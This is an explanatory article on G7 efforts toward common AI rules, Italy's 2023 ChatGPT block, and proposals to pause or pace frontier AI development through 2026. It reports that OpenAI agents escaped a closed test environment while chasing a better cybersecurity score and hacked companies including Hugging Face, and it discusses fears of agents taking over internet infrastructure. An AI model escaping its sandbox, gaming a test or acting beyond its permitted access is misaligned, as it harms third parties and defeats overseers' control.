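# Common AI rules in the G7 and the debate over pausing frontier AI development

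## The G7, frontier AI and the events of spring 2023

The Group of Seven (G7) is a forum in which the governments of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States coordinate policy. The European Union also takes part but never holds the presidency. The leaders meet at an annual summit, and their ministers for finance, trade, digital policy and other fields meet separately. In the spring of 2023, a few weeks after an open letter called for a halt to training the most capable AI systems, the G7 began work on common rules for those systems.

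The G7 has no founding treaty and no permanent secretariat. One country holds the presidency for a calendar year, sets the agenda and supplies the officials who run the work. Japan held it in 2023, after Germany and before Italy, Canada and France. Each new presidency can continue its predecessor's projects or drop them. Decisions need consensus, so any government can block wording it dislikes. The G7 also has no power to penalise anyone. A government that ignores a G7 commitment risks little beyond some embarrassment, and a company risks nothing until a member writes the commitment into its own law. For France, Germany and Italy, much of that law comes from the EU.

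### How companies build frontier models

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its time. In spring 2023 the best-known example was GPT-4, made by OpenAI, the San Francisco company that runs the chatbot ChatGPT.

Such a model is a large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train one, a company gathers an enormous amount of text, cuts it into short pieces (tokens) and has the model predict each token from the ones before it. A program compares the predictions with the real text and adjusts every parameter slightly to make them more accurate. After enough rounds the model can translate, summarise and write working code, although nobody programmed those abilities individually. A shorter second stage trains it to follow instructions and refuse some requests. Developers discover much of what a new model can do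 only by testing it after training.

Training compute is the total arithmetic that goes into this process. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. A common rule of thumb for language models is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

where the six stands for about two operations per parameter to make a guess and four to work out the correction. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and trained on about 300 billion tokens, so the rule gives roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP. One chip that kept up a hundred trillion operations a second would need about a century for that. A thousand of them working together would need a little over five weeks.

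Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable. Kahn (2023), in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign*, made the same point about larger models and those trained on more specialised chips. Compute is also useful to lawmakers because a company can estimate it before training begins, when there is no finished model to test. But it is only a proxy for capability, because developers reach the same capability with less compute as methods improve.

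Few companies develop frontier AI, because it requires thousands of scarce chips, a data centre to house them and a large team of specialists, all paid for long before any revenue arrives. Most of these companies are American, largely because the United States has the biggest cloud-computing companies, the leading designer of AI chips (Nvidia) and investors willing to spend on this scale. OpenAI took billions of dollars from Microsoft. Google could pay for its own models, and Anthropic, another American developer, was founded by researchers who had left OpenAI. So when the G7 discusses frontier AI, the other six countries are mostly discussing American companies. The G7 does not include China, which has its own developers.

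In this debate, guardrails are rules and safeguards, voluntary or legal, meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. The digital ministers of the G7 (2023) agreed in September of that year that advanced AI needs "appropriate guardrails, based on risks", but left each member free to choose legislation, voluntary commitments or a mixture. A pause is a narrower measure that halts the training of models above a stated level, for a fixed time or until a condition is met. Companies can still sell and improve their existing models during a pause. The level is the hard part to define, and compute is the measure usually proposed.

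### March and April 2023: GPT-4, the letter and Italy's block

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, less than four months after ChatGPT had gone online and become, to OpenAI's own surprise, enormously popular.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published the open letter. It is dated 22 March, but most people heard of it on 29 March, when the press reported it widely. Kahn reported that more than 1,100 people had signed by then, including Elon Musk and the deep-learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio. They asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree to one.

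On 30 March, a day after those headlines, Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The Garante had its own reasons for the order, which it announced on 31 March. AGI's *Raccolta illecita di dati", dal Garante stop a ChatGPT* (2023) reported that day that ChatGPT had had a data breach on 20 March involving users' conversations and subscribers' payment information.

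The legal ground was the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, which lets a national authority limit or ban the processing of personal data. Liguori and Foco (2023), in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing*, set out what the Garante had found:

- OpenAI gave no proper notice to the people whose data it collected.
- It had no valid legal basis for using personal data to train its models.
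- ChatGPT sometimes produced false information about real people, which put OpenAI in breach of the GDPR's accuracy requirement.
- OpenAI's terms reserved the service for people aged 13 and over, but nothing checked a user's age.

OpenAI responded by closing ChatGPT to users in Italy. The Next Web's *ChatGPT is back in Italy* (2023) described Italy as the first Western country to ban access to it.

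OpenAI's managers met the Garante's commissioners by video on 5 April and asked for an end to the block. Six days later the authority responded with nine orders, set out in the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023). OpenAI had until 30 April to carry out seven of them, and the block would lapse only once it had done so. It had to publish an explanation of how it used personal data in training and show the notice to users at sign-up. It had to give people in Italy, whether or not they used ChatGPT, ways to object to that use and to have false statements about themselves corrected or erased, with a separate tool for users who objected to training on their own chats. It also had to stop citing its contract with users as the legal basis for training, and to ask every user's age on first access. The other two orders, which had later deadlines,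 required a plan for verifying users' ages and an information campaign in the Italian media.

ChatGPT returned to Italy on 28 April. *ChatGPT is back in Italy after OpenAI met regulators’ privacy demands* (Chan, 2023) reports that OpenAI had added information about its training data, an age check at sign-up, and a form with which users across the EU could object to the use of their data. The Garante had asked for such tools only for people in Italy. Age verification and the media campaign were still outstanding, according to *Italy’s Garante imposes and then withdraws a ban on ChatGPT* (Privacy Laws & Business). The European Data Protection Board had also set up a task force to look into the matter.

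### How the Italian case ended

The investigation continued for a year and a half after the block ended. On 2 November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million and ordered it to run a six-month public information campaign. In December, Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) described this as the first GDPR fine on generative AI. The Garante said OpenAI had not notified it of the March 2023 breach, had not identified a legal basis before training on personal data, had not given users enough information, had no means of checking ages and had never run the campaign ordered in April 2023.

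OpenAI went to court and won on jurisdiction. Under the GDPR's "one-stop-shop" rule, a company that handles data across several EU countries answers to a single lead authority, in the country of its main or only European establishment. OpenAI had no European establishment when it launched ChatGPT, so every national authority could act. It set up an Irish subsidiary in March 2023, and the Irish authority recognised that subsidiary as OpenAI's establishment on 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante had opened formal proceedings. The Garante argued that it could still rule on violations already complete by that date. The Tribunale di Roma (2026) disagreed in its judgment of 18 March 2026. Relying on a 2019 opinion of the European data-protection board, it held that a pending case must pass to the new lead authority unless the first authority has already reached a final decision. The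 Garante did not reach its final decision until November 2024. Other European authorities had already sent their files on OpenAI to the Irish authority, according to PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026).

The judge annulled the fine and the campaign without deciding whether OpenAI had broken privacy law. In principle, the Irish authority is now responsible for deciding that. The lawsuit did not cover the 2023 block. The Garante per la protezione dei dati personali has temporarily removed its *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024) from its website, according to a notice there.

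The case offers evidence for both sides of the debate over common rules. A single regulator with a binding law and a market that OpenAI did not want to lose obtained changes to a leading AI product in about four weeks, which no G7 text could have done. Yet the penalty collapsed because authorities applying the same law had to settle which of them was in charge, and the G7 countries do not even share a law. Italy's block concerned the data of people in Italy. It was not a pause on frontier development, because it set no limit on how capable OpenAI's next model could be.

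### The G7 meetings in Takasaki and Hiroshima

The day after ChatGPT returned to Italy, the G7's digital ministers met in Takasaki, Japan. Their *Ministerial Declaration* (2023) covers AI alongside data flows, undersea cables and the war in Ukraine. The ministers favoured AI regulation "based on risk", meaning stricter rules for more dangerous uses, and an open environment for developers. They also accepted that their policy instruments "may vary across G-7 members", according to a Reuters report in Insurance Journal (2023).

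The EU and Japan wanted different kinds of rules. The EU was working on its AI Act, a binding law on which members of the European Parliament had reached a preliminary deal two days before the meeting. Japan, which chaired the meeting, wanted looser rules, and its industry minister, Yasutoshi Nishimura, spoke of "agile or flexible governance, rather than preemptive, catch-all regulation". The ministers agreed on an action plan to make their tools for trustworthy AI work together across borders, and on more talks about generative AI, which produces text or images. The French digital minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, rejected a pause when asked about one, telling Reuters that innovation should continue within guardrails that democracies set.

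The leaders met in Hiroshima from 19 to 21 May. In their communiqué they conceded that international governance of new digital technologies had "not necessarily kept pace", a line RTÉ quoted. Gulf Today's *G7 calls for responsible use of generative artificial intelligence* (2023) reported that they told their ministers to set up the Hiroshima AI process, a working group that would discuss generative AI by the end of the year. The group could discuss a broad range of topics, but the instruction did not commit anyone to passing a law. By September the ministers had drafted ten principles for developers, which included safety measures before release and public reporting of what a model can and cannot do, but none that would have stopped or capped a training run. The list became the basis of a voluntary Code of Conduct that October.

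### Two separate questions

The G7 talks raise the question of whether governments with different laws and industries can agree on common rules, while the letter raises the question of whether frontier development should stop or slow down. Press coverage that spring often treated the two as a single story about reining in AI.

In Takasaki, Barrot supported common guardrails but opposed a pause. The two positions are compatible, because governments can agree on how companies should test models, label AI-generated images or report accidents while still wanting the next model as soon as possible.

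Someone who signed the letter could just as coherently want a pause but expect very little from the G7, which works by consensus, cannot punish anyone and leaves out China. That person might hope to get a pause by another route. The signatories appealed first to the laboratories, most of which are under US jurisdiction.

If governments wanted to impose a pause on companies in several countries, they would need to agree on where the limit lies and how to enforce it. Doubts about G7 agreement therefore also apply to a pause of this kind, but they have no bearing on whether six months without larger training runs would make AI any safer.

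## The case for a pause or a slowdown

People who want to slow frontier AI worry that developers are making models more capable faster than anyone is learning to control them, but they disagree about the remedy. Some asked in 2023 for a halt of a few months. Others want development to stop until scientists know how to do it safely. A later and more cautious group, which includes the heads of the largest AI companies, would let training continue at a slower rate, or stop it only when a specified danger appears.

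### The six-month pause

The Future of Life Institute's March 2023 open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, called for a pause only on training systems more powerful than GPT-4. It asked for more work on existing models to make them more accurate, more robust and easier to interpret. The letter did not define "more powerful", and OpenAI had kept GPT-4's size and training compute secret, so a rival could not have known for certain whether the pause covered its next model.

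The six-month halt was to begin immediately, be public and verifiable, and include "all key actors." The signatories did not name those actors or explain how anyone would verify their compliance. Their closest proposal to a verification method was oversight of large pools of computing power, which they listed among several longer-term measures. They also did not say which governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused to pause, or under what law.

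During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write and implement shared safety protocols, with outside auditors checking the results. A system built to those protocols should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". Developers would also help policymakers set up AI regulators, liability rules for AI harms, watermarks for synthetic media, certification of models and public funding for safety research. Legislatures rarely create a regulator in six months, so the signatories probably did not expect to finish the policy work before training resumed.

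Laid out in steps, their argument runs roughly like this:

1. AI systems that can compete with people at general tasks may do profound harm to society.
2. Nobody should build a powerful AI system without well-founded confidence that its effects will be good and its risks manageable. The more powerful the system, the stronger that confidence needs to be.
3. Nobody has that confidence about the next models, because developers cannot understand, predict or reliably control the ones they already have.
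4. Developers will not stop to acquire it on their own, because each is racing the others.
5. A shared pause of at least six months would give them and outside experts time to agree on safety protocols.
6. So all laboratories should pause together, and governments should make them do it if they refuse.

Much of this was less radical than the headlines suggested. OpenAI had written in February 2023 that developers might at some point need independent review before training new systems, and that the most advanced projects might have to limit how fast their training compute grew. The signatories quoted this passage and replied that these measures were already needed.

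The claim about six months carries the most weight and has the least behind it. Nobody in 2023 knew how to show that a large language model was safe beyond a reasonable doubt, and the signatories gave no reason to expect a method by the autumn. Someone could accept everything else in the argument and still conclude that the pause was pointless, or that it should be far longer. The reason for stopping was a lack of knowledge, and the passing of six months does not supply it. (The words "at least" do leave room for an extension.)

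The signatories also argued that society had held back other dangerous technologies before, such as human cloning and the genetic modification of human embryos. These cases show that scientists sometimes refrain from what they could do. But none of them involved a popular commercial product that several rich companies were competing to improve, and the letter's own account of a race suggests that such competition makes restraint much harder.

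Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, favours slowing down now but thinks the proposal in the 2023 letter "made little sense". The models of that time could not act coherently in the world and were not capable of serious deception or cyberattacks. Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that slowing down to study their alignment risks would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. (Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend.) This is a good objection to the technical half of the letter but a much weaker one to the policy half, since lawmakers could have written liability rules or set up a regulator without a more dangerous model to study.

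Some of the people asking for a pause ran AI companies. Kahn's report in Fortune listed Emad Mostaque of Stability AI, which makes image generators, and Connor Leahy of Conjecture, a smaller laboratory. Two days after the letter became news, the Future of Life Institute acknowledged in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) that the signatories did not agree on everything. It also admitted that somebody had maliciously added false names before publication, and said it had since tightened its checks. No major laboratory adopted the pause, and no government imposed one.

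### A halt with no end date

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American researcher and writer who has worked on artificial general intelligence since 2001, according to Business Insider, replied in Time on the day the press reported the letter. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn’t Enough*, Yudkowsky (2023) wrote that a six-month moratorium would be better than none and that he respected the people who had signed. He did not sign because he thought they were understating the danger and asking for too little.

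The letter was about systems that compete with people, but Yudkowsky is concerned with what happens once a system is smarter than people. He thinks nobody can calculate in advance when that will happen, and that a laboratory might cross that threshold without noticing. He expects that such a system, if built with present methods, would neither do what its makers want nor care about human life, and he thinks the most likely result is that everyone dies.

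Engineers normally learn from failures, such as a bridge collapse, and use what they learn to improve the next design. Yudkowsky argues that developers of frontier AI can't rely on this method because nobody would survive the first serious failure. In his view, the work has to be right on the first critical attempt, which would be extremely hard even in a mature science, and AI safety research is very far behind capabilities research.

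He thought that learning to make a superhuman system safe could reasonably take half as long as it took researchers to get from the first ideas about artificial intelligence to the systems of 2023, which was more than sixty years. Thirty years is sixty times the six-month pause proposed in the letter. His estimate is based on an analogy between two research problems, not on data, but even if it were ten times too long, six months would cover only a sixth of the time needed.

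Yudkowsky wanted the moratorium to be indefinite and worldwide, with no exception for governments or armed forces. States would close the large computing clusters, cap the compute that anyone may use to train a model, and lower the cap as training methods improved. They would also track every advanced chip sold. If a country outside the agreement built a large cluster, he argued, the others should be willing to destroy the cluster from the air. He also wrote that nuclear powers should accept some risk of nuclear exchange if that reduces the risk of large training runs.

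That last passage drew much of the attention, but it follows from the rest. If one large training run anywhere might kill everyone, an agreement that fails to prevent even one such run is worth little, and states have gone to war over much smaller dangers. The claim to dispute is the earlier one, that extinction is the default outcome. Amodei (2026) disputes it in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, arguing that the size of the risk depends on how carefully people build and govern AI, and that the right choices can make it very small. Neither man can point to a test that settles the matter, because nobody has built the kind of system they disagree about.

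Support for an indefinite halt spread well beyond Yudkowsky's readers. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a Statement on Superintelligence, a one-sentence call to prohibit the development of AI that far exceeds human abilities. In *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the institute said the prohibition should remain in place until there is both broad scientific agreement that developers can build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and "strong public buy-in".

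One signatory stressed in Asia Times that the statement called for a global ban, not a temporary pause like the one proposed in 2023. The ban was meant to prevent dangers ranging from economic upheaval and threats to civil liberties to human extinction, according to The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence*.

An unusually mixed group signed the call for a ban on AI superintelligence. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) listed the Duke and Duchess of Sussex, former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, and Geoffrey Hinton, one of the scientists behind modern neural networks. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatories, including five Nobel laureates, and called the group the broadest ever to sign an open letter on AI safety.

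Such a coalition can more easily sign one sentence than a policy, but the brevity leaves gaps. The signatories named no enforcer. They also aimed the ban at a goal, superintelligence, whereas the 2023 letter targeted an activity that somebody could at least try to measure. Several companies say openly that they are working towards superintelligence. A legislator would have to decide whether the next model any of them trains counts as "development of superintelligence" or as an ordinary product, and the sentence provides little basis for deciding.

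The Statement on Superintelligence also does not say how anyone would recognise public buy-in. Opinion polls are the obvious way to measure it, and a commenter on a forum post of the same name (plex, 2025) gave figures from a survey circulated with the statement. In that survey, 64% thought superhuman AI should at least wait until it is proven safe, while 5% supported fast development without regulation. These figures suggest that the condition of public buy-in was far from met in 2025, but a future government could not use them to determine how large a majority would satisfy it.

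### If-then commitments

A conditional pause avoids the argument over whether AI is already too dangerous. Its supporters ask developers to agree in advance on what would be too dangerous and how they would respond. In such an if-then commitment, a developer names a capability that would create a serious risk, tests its models for it at set points during and after training, and specifies the safeguards that a model with that capability must have. The developer also promises not to go further until those safeguards are in place.

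A conditional agreement is attractive because people who disagree about when a dangerous AI capability will arrive can still sign it. Those who think the capability is decades away give up almost nothing, since the restrictions would not apply for a long time, while those who expect it next year get restrictions that would apply then.

Anthropic released the first company policy of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and more than sixteen developers had committed to safety plans of their own by early 2025. Under the October 2024 version, a model crossed one threshold if it could significantly help people with only a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic then had to protect the model's parameters against theft by most criminal groups and make it hard for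 users to get such help from the model. If Anthropic could not do this, even with equally protective stopgap measures, it had to withdraw the model and hold off training anything equally capable until the security was ready.

Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the threshold, so it applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution and released the model in May 2025 without a halt. A conditional pause should usually work this way, because the threat of having to stop gives a company a reason to build safeguards early.

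The weakness is that the company chooses the threshold, runs the tests, judges the results and can rewrite the policy. Anthropic did so in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the pledge to pause development whenever adequate safeguards were missing. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new version replaces the pledge with published plans for safety work and regular reports on the risks that Anthropic's models pose.

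One view is that a careful developer that paused alone could leave the world less safe than if no one paused. Its competitors would carry on, and those with the weakest safeguards would end up setting the pace. The developer that paused would also lose the revenue and the advanced models it needs for safety research.

That is a serious argument, and it changes the commitment a good deal. The old rule required a pause if a model was dangerous and the safeguards were missing. The new rule requires one only if Anthropic also has a comfortable lead. Amodei said in November 2026 that American frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart", The Business Times reported in *‘Beyond our control’*. If he is right, Anthropic will seldom have such a lead, and it is least likely to have one in a close race, when the temptation to cut corners is greatest. Anthropic can still choose to pause,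 and it delayed the training of a new model that same month, but outsiders can no longer count on it to do so.

### The employees' letter

The argument against stopping alone does not rule out a coordinated stop, and by the summer of 2026 many people inside the companies were asking how to arrange one. On 28 July a group of them published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier". By the end of the first day 1,134 people had signed it, all of whom worked at companies building frontier models, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026). A few days later Willison (2026) gave the number as 1,324. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, who had left to start his own laboratory.

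Their concern was more specific than that of the 2023 signatories. The leading companies believe they may soon be able to automate AI research, with AI systems doing most of the work of designing their successors, and nobody can predict well how much that would speed up progress. The employees therefore asked the US government to support work with other countries on the technical methods and rules needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026).

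The signatories asked for tools to slow AI development if that ever became necessary, as Nolan (2026) described in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. The statement was easy to support because it left the decision to use those tools for later. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it, as Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, noted with some surprise in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The 1,300 signatures cannot be counted as support for an immediate slowdown, because the signatories did not ask for one.

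The statement came a week after OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, had broken out of a closed test environment while trying to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. The agents reached the internet and hacked at least two companies, including Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then told a podcast that the industry might have to pace development to give society time to adapt.

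The prisoner's dilemma in that headline is a standard model from game theory, and a small example with invented numbers shows what sort of help the companies would need. Suppose two developers each choose whether to race or hold back:

- If both hold back, each gets 3 points.
- If both race, each gets 1.
- If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0.

Suppose two AI developers each choose whether to race or hold back. Each gets 3 points if both hold back and 1 point if both race, but a developer always earns one point more by racing, whatever the other does. So both race, although both would prefer that both held back. Promising to hold back does not help, because each would gain by breaking the promise, so they need someone who can punish a developer that breaks it.

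Now suppose that racing alone is worth only 2, because an uncontrollable system would hurt the winner too. A developer that trusts its rival to hold back will also hold back, since 3 is more than 2. It will race only if it fears that its rival is racing. The companies might then not need an outside enforcer, provided that each can see what the other is doing. Much of the disagreement over voluntary pacing is about which of these two games the companies are playing, and their executives may not know themselves.

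### Amodei's three steps

In September 2026 Amodei went further than the employees' letter and argued that the slowdown should start. First, he said, AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. His second reason was the attack on Hugging Face, which did little damage but which he took as evidence of how a more capable group of agents with the same faults might behave. He worried that within six to twelve months such a group could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

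The forecast is his own judgement, and he offered no calculation for it, but the underlying point holds without the forecast. If a system becomes more capable while its tendency to misbehave stays the same, the same misbehaviour does more harm, so developers have to reduce that tendency at least as fast as capability rises. Pacing slows the growth in capability so that efforts to reduce misbehaviour can catch up.

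He was explicit that pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress. Companies would take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outsiders would confirm that they had. His plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. Every frontier company gives a team of independent evaluators ongoing access like that of an employee. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine the training process as well as finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step on its own.
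2. Frontier companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Parts of this are legally difficult and need government support. (Competition law in most countries is suspicious of rivals who agree to hold back a product.)
3. The United States and other democracies try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, as far as that is possible and as far as they can verify compliance.

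The evaluators are the most important part of the plan, because without them no company can tell whether its rivals are slowing down. In the example above, they would be enough in the game where the payoff for racing alone is 2. In the harsher game, they would only reveal the cheating, and the plan would depend on governments.

Amodei also tried to answer a question he thinks the 2023 letter left open, which is how to use the time. He argued that current models provide rich evidence about how alignment succeeds and fails, so an extra year or two before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. He would spend it on alignment and on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* adds longer testing and better operational discipline to the list. The estimate of a year or two is again his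 own, but it is more persuasive than a similar claim would have been in 2023 because researchers now have misbehaving agents to examine.

Altman replied that he agreed, that OpenAI had been discussing pacing for weeks, and that it would accept evaluators on the same terms. Three days after the essay appeared, he added that "pacing is not stopping" and that OpenAI would slow down without waiting for Congress (Constantin, 2026, *Sam Altman: OpenAI won't wait for Congress to slow AI down*). Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, also expressed support, but does not quote him, so it is hard to tell whether Hassabis backed the whole plan or only its general direction.

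Elon Musk, who had signed the 2023 letter and now ran his own frontier developer, wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that he did not commit to any particular policy. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reported that Musk later said research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public.

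Withholding a model from the public would not address either of Amodei's worries. A company can use an unreleased model to build the next one, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in an internal test. Musk's position is therefore closer to limiting product releases than to slowing frontier development, and calling it agreement with Amodei overstates how much they have in common.

### New positions in November 2026

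Two months later, on 22 November, Pachocki made a more specific proposal. He suggested that developers agree on common limits to capability and promise not to cross them until they can understand and monitor their models' behaviour well enough to pass a concrete milestone. This is an if-then commitment for the whole industry. Altman endorsed the idea. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* noted that Pachocki gave no value or date for the first limit.

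Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, built on it on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposed limits on how much smarter than people AI may become. The limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. Before passing a capability threshold, a developer would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards, beginning with the ability to monitor the model. Altman and Brockman reasoned that even a system that shared human values perfectly might be beyond human control if people could no longer follow what it was doing.

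OpenAI would measure capability partly by perplexity, which expresses how well a model predicts text. For a passage of N tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ )

where pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next at position i. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were guessing among four equally likely options. A better predictor has a lower figure.

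A perplexity limit can be stated as a number, unlike "more powerful than GPT-4". But perplexity depends on the test passage and on how a developer splits text into tokens, so figures from two laboratories are hard to compare. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*, Pachocki conceded this and also that perplexity does not capture the gains models make by reasoning step by step. A developer could therefore stay within a perplexity limit and still make its system considerably more capable.

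Amodei published the second part of his essay a few hours before OpenAI's. He still considered stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever concluded that it could not build AI safely. He wanted more from the law than he had in September, and now proposed federal legislation covering risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improvement, and pacing.

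The proposed regulator would be fairly strong. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) explained that companies would have to assess a new model's risks before training it, before using it internally and before selling it, and that the regulator could ban the release of a model that proved too dangerous. The government could also temporarily halt the development of a model too powerful to contain. So although Amodei rejects a pause, his proposal amounts to a conditional one, which the state could order when a specified danger appears.

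The newest idea is the speed limit, which would make a developer with a much more capable model wait 60 to 90 days before using it to build a successor. Even if AI systems did all the research and the rest of the work took no time, a 60-day wait would allow only about six generations a year, and a 90-day wait about four. Evaluators would have the waiting period to find out what each generation can do. However, the rule would not limit the size of the jump in capability from one generation to the next, which is what worries people most about recursive self-improvement.

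People who want a stricter policy were only partly satisfied. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz supported the five elements but complained that Amodei asserts that Anthropic can build AI safely and does not explain why he believes it or how he would find out if he were wrong. He also wanted Amodei to say plainly whether a pause would be desirable if every relevant country joined. That is a fair request, because the answer would show whether Amodei shares the goal of those who support a halt and only doubts that China would stop, or disagrees with them about how dangerous AI is.

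### The proposals compared

| Proposal | Trigger | Duration | Scope | Enforcer | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | None; start at once | At least six months | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, at all laboratories | The laboratories, or governments if they refuse | End of the period, ideally with shared safety protocols in place |
| Yudkowsky, March 2023 | None; start at once | Indefinite | All large training runs worldwide, including military ones | States, by force if necessary | Not stated; in effect, a solution to the safety problem |
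| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | None; start at once | Until both conditions hold | Development of superintelligence | Not named | Scientific consensus on safety, and strong public buy-in |
| Anthropic's policy, October 2024 version | A model reaches a danger threshold and lacks the matching safeguards | Until the safeguards exist | Anthropic's own models at or above that level | Anthropic | Required safeguards in place |
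| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Left for later | Left for later | Automated AI development | The US government, with other countries | Left for later |
| Amodei, September 2026 | Recursive self-improvement and the Hugging Face attack | No fixed term; even a year or two would help | Frontier companies, in democracies first | Evaluators check; companies and governments set the limits | No halt, so nothing to resume |
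| Amodei, November 2026 | A much more capable model, or one too powerful to contain | 60 to 90 days for the first; a temporary halt for the second | Frontier developers under US law | The US government | End of the waiting period; for a halt, not specified |
| OpenAI, November 2026 | A model reaches an agreed capability threshold | Until the developer meets the safety standard | All frontier laboratories | Not named | Proof of sufficient safeguards, beginning with monitoring |

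Who would enforce the rules is the least settled part of almost every proposal. Altman and Brockman want laboratories to follow common standards, but they give governments no specific role and do not explain who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. They complain that OpenAI has been making costly safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards, which is a good reason to want an enforcer.

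Dave Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, objects to letting AI companies set the pace themselves. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse. But he points out that Anthropic was winning the race at the time and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading company has an obvious interest in rules that preserve its lead. Karpf grants that Amodei's concern might be sincere, and Anthropic's interest does not make Amodei's argument wrong, but it gives other people a reason not to let him decide how fast frontier AI should develop.

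By November Amodei had accepted much of that point, writing that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. His plan now depends on Congress, where the Democrats' victories in that month's midterm elections improved its chances. But Donald Trump has opposed broad restrictions on AI development, and if he vetoed such a law, Congress would have to override him.

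## The case against a pause

Opponents of a pause often disagree with one another more than with the people who want one, so a good answer to one opponent may not address another's objection. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, thinks the 2023 letter greatly overrated the technology, and she wants tighter rules for the companies that sell it. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells chips to those companies, also rejects a slowdown, according to Asianet Newsable's *AI Slowdown Debate Splits Tech CEOs* (2026), but not because he thinks AI is overrated.

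### Present harms

The letter cited a 2021 paper, "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", whose title describes language models as systems that string words together by probability without understanding them. Three of its authors promptly criticised the letter, according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. On 31 March 2023, Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell set out their objections in a joint statement from Gebru's research institute, DAIR (2023).

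They argued that AI already does harm because companies choose to exploit workers, take other people's data to build their products, and flood the world with synthetic media, while a few people gain power at everyone else's expense. They also argued that talk of "powerful digital minds" distracts from these harms and makes the systems look more capable than they are, so people trust them too readily and blame the machine for its builders' decisions.

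They wanted laws that require developers to disclose their training data and model designs, make it clear when people are looking at synthetic media, and hold developers responsible for what their systems produce. They also wanted artists, gig workers and the people who filter disturbing AI output to have a say. A pause would do none of this, because it would only slow development in a direction they objected to.

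Meyer (2023), in *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call*, reported a similar argument from the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan. A pause would do nothing about misinformation, the unpaid use of artists' work or leaks of personal data, because the models responsible would stay on sale. George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, applied the same reasoning to hacking in September 2026, when he pointed out that models already available can behave dangerously. (His company sells protection against such attacks.)

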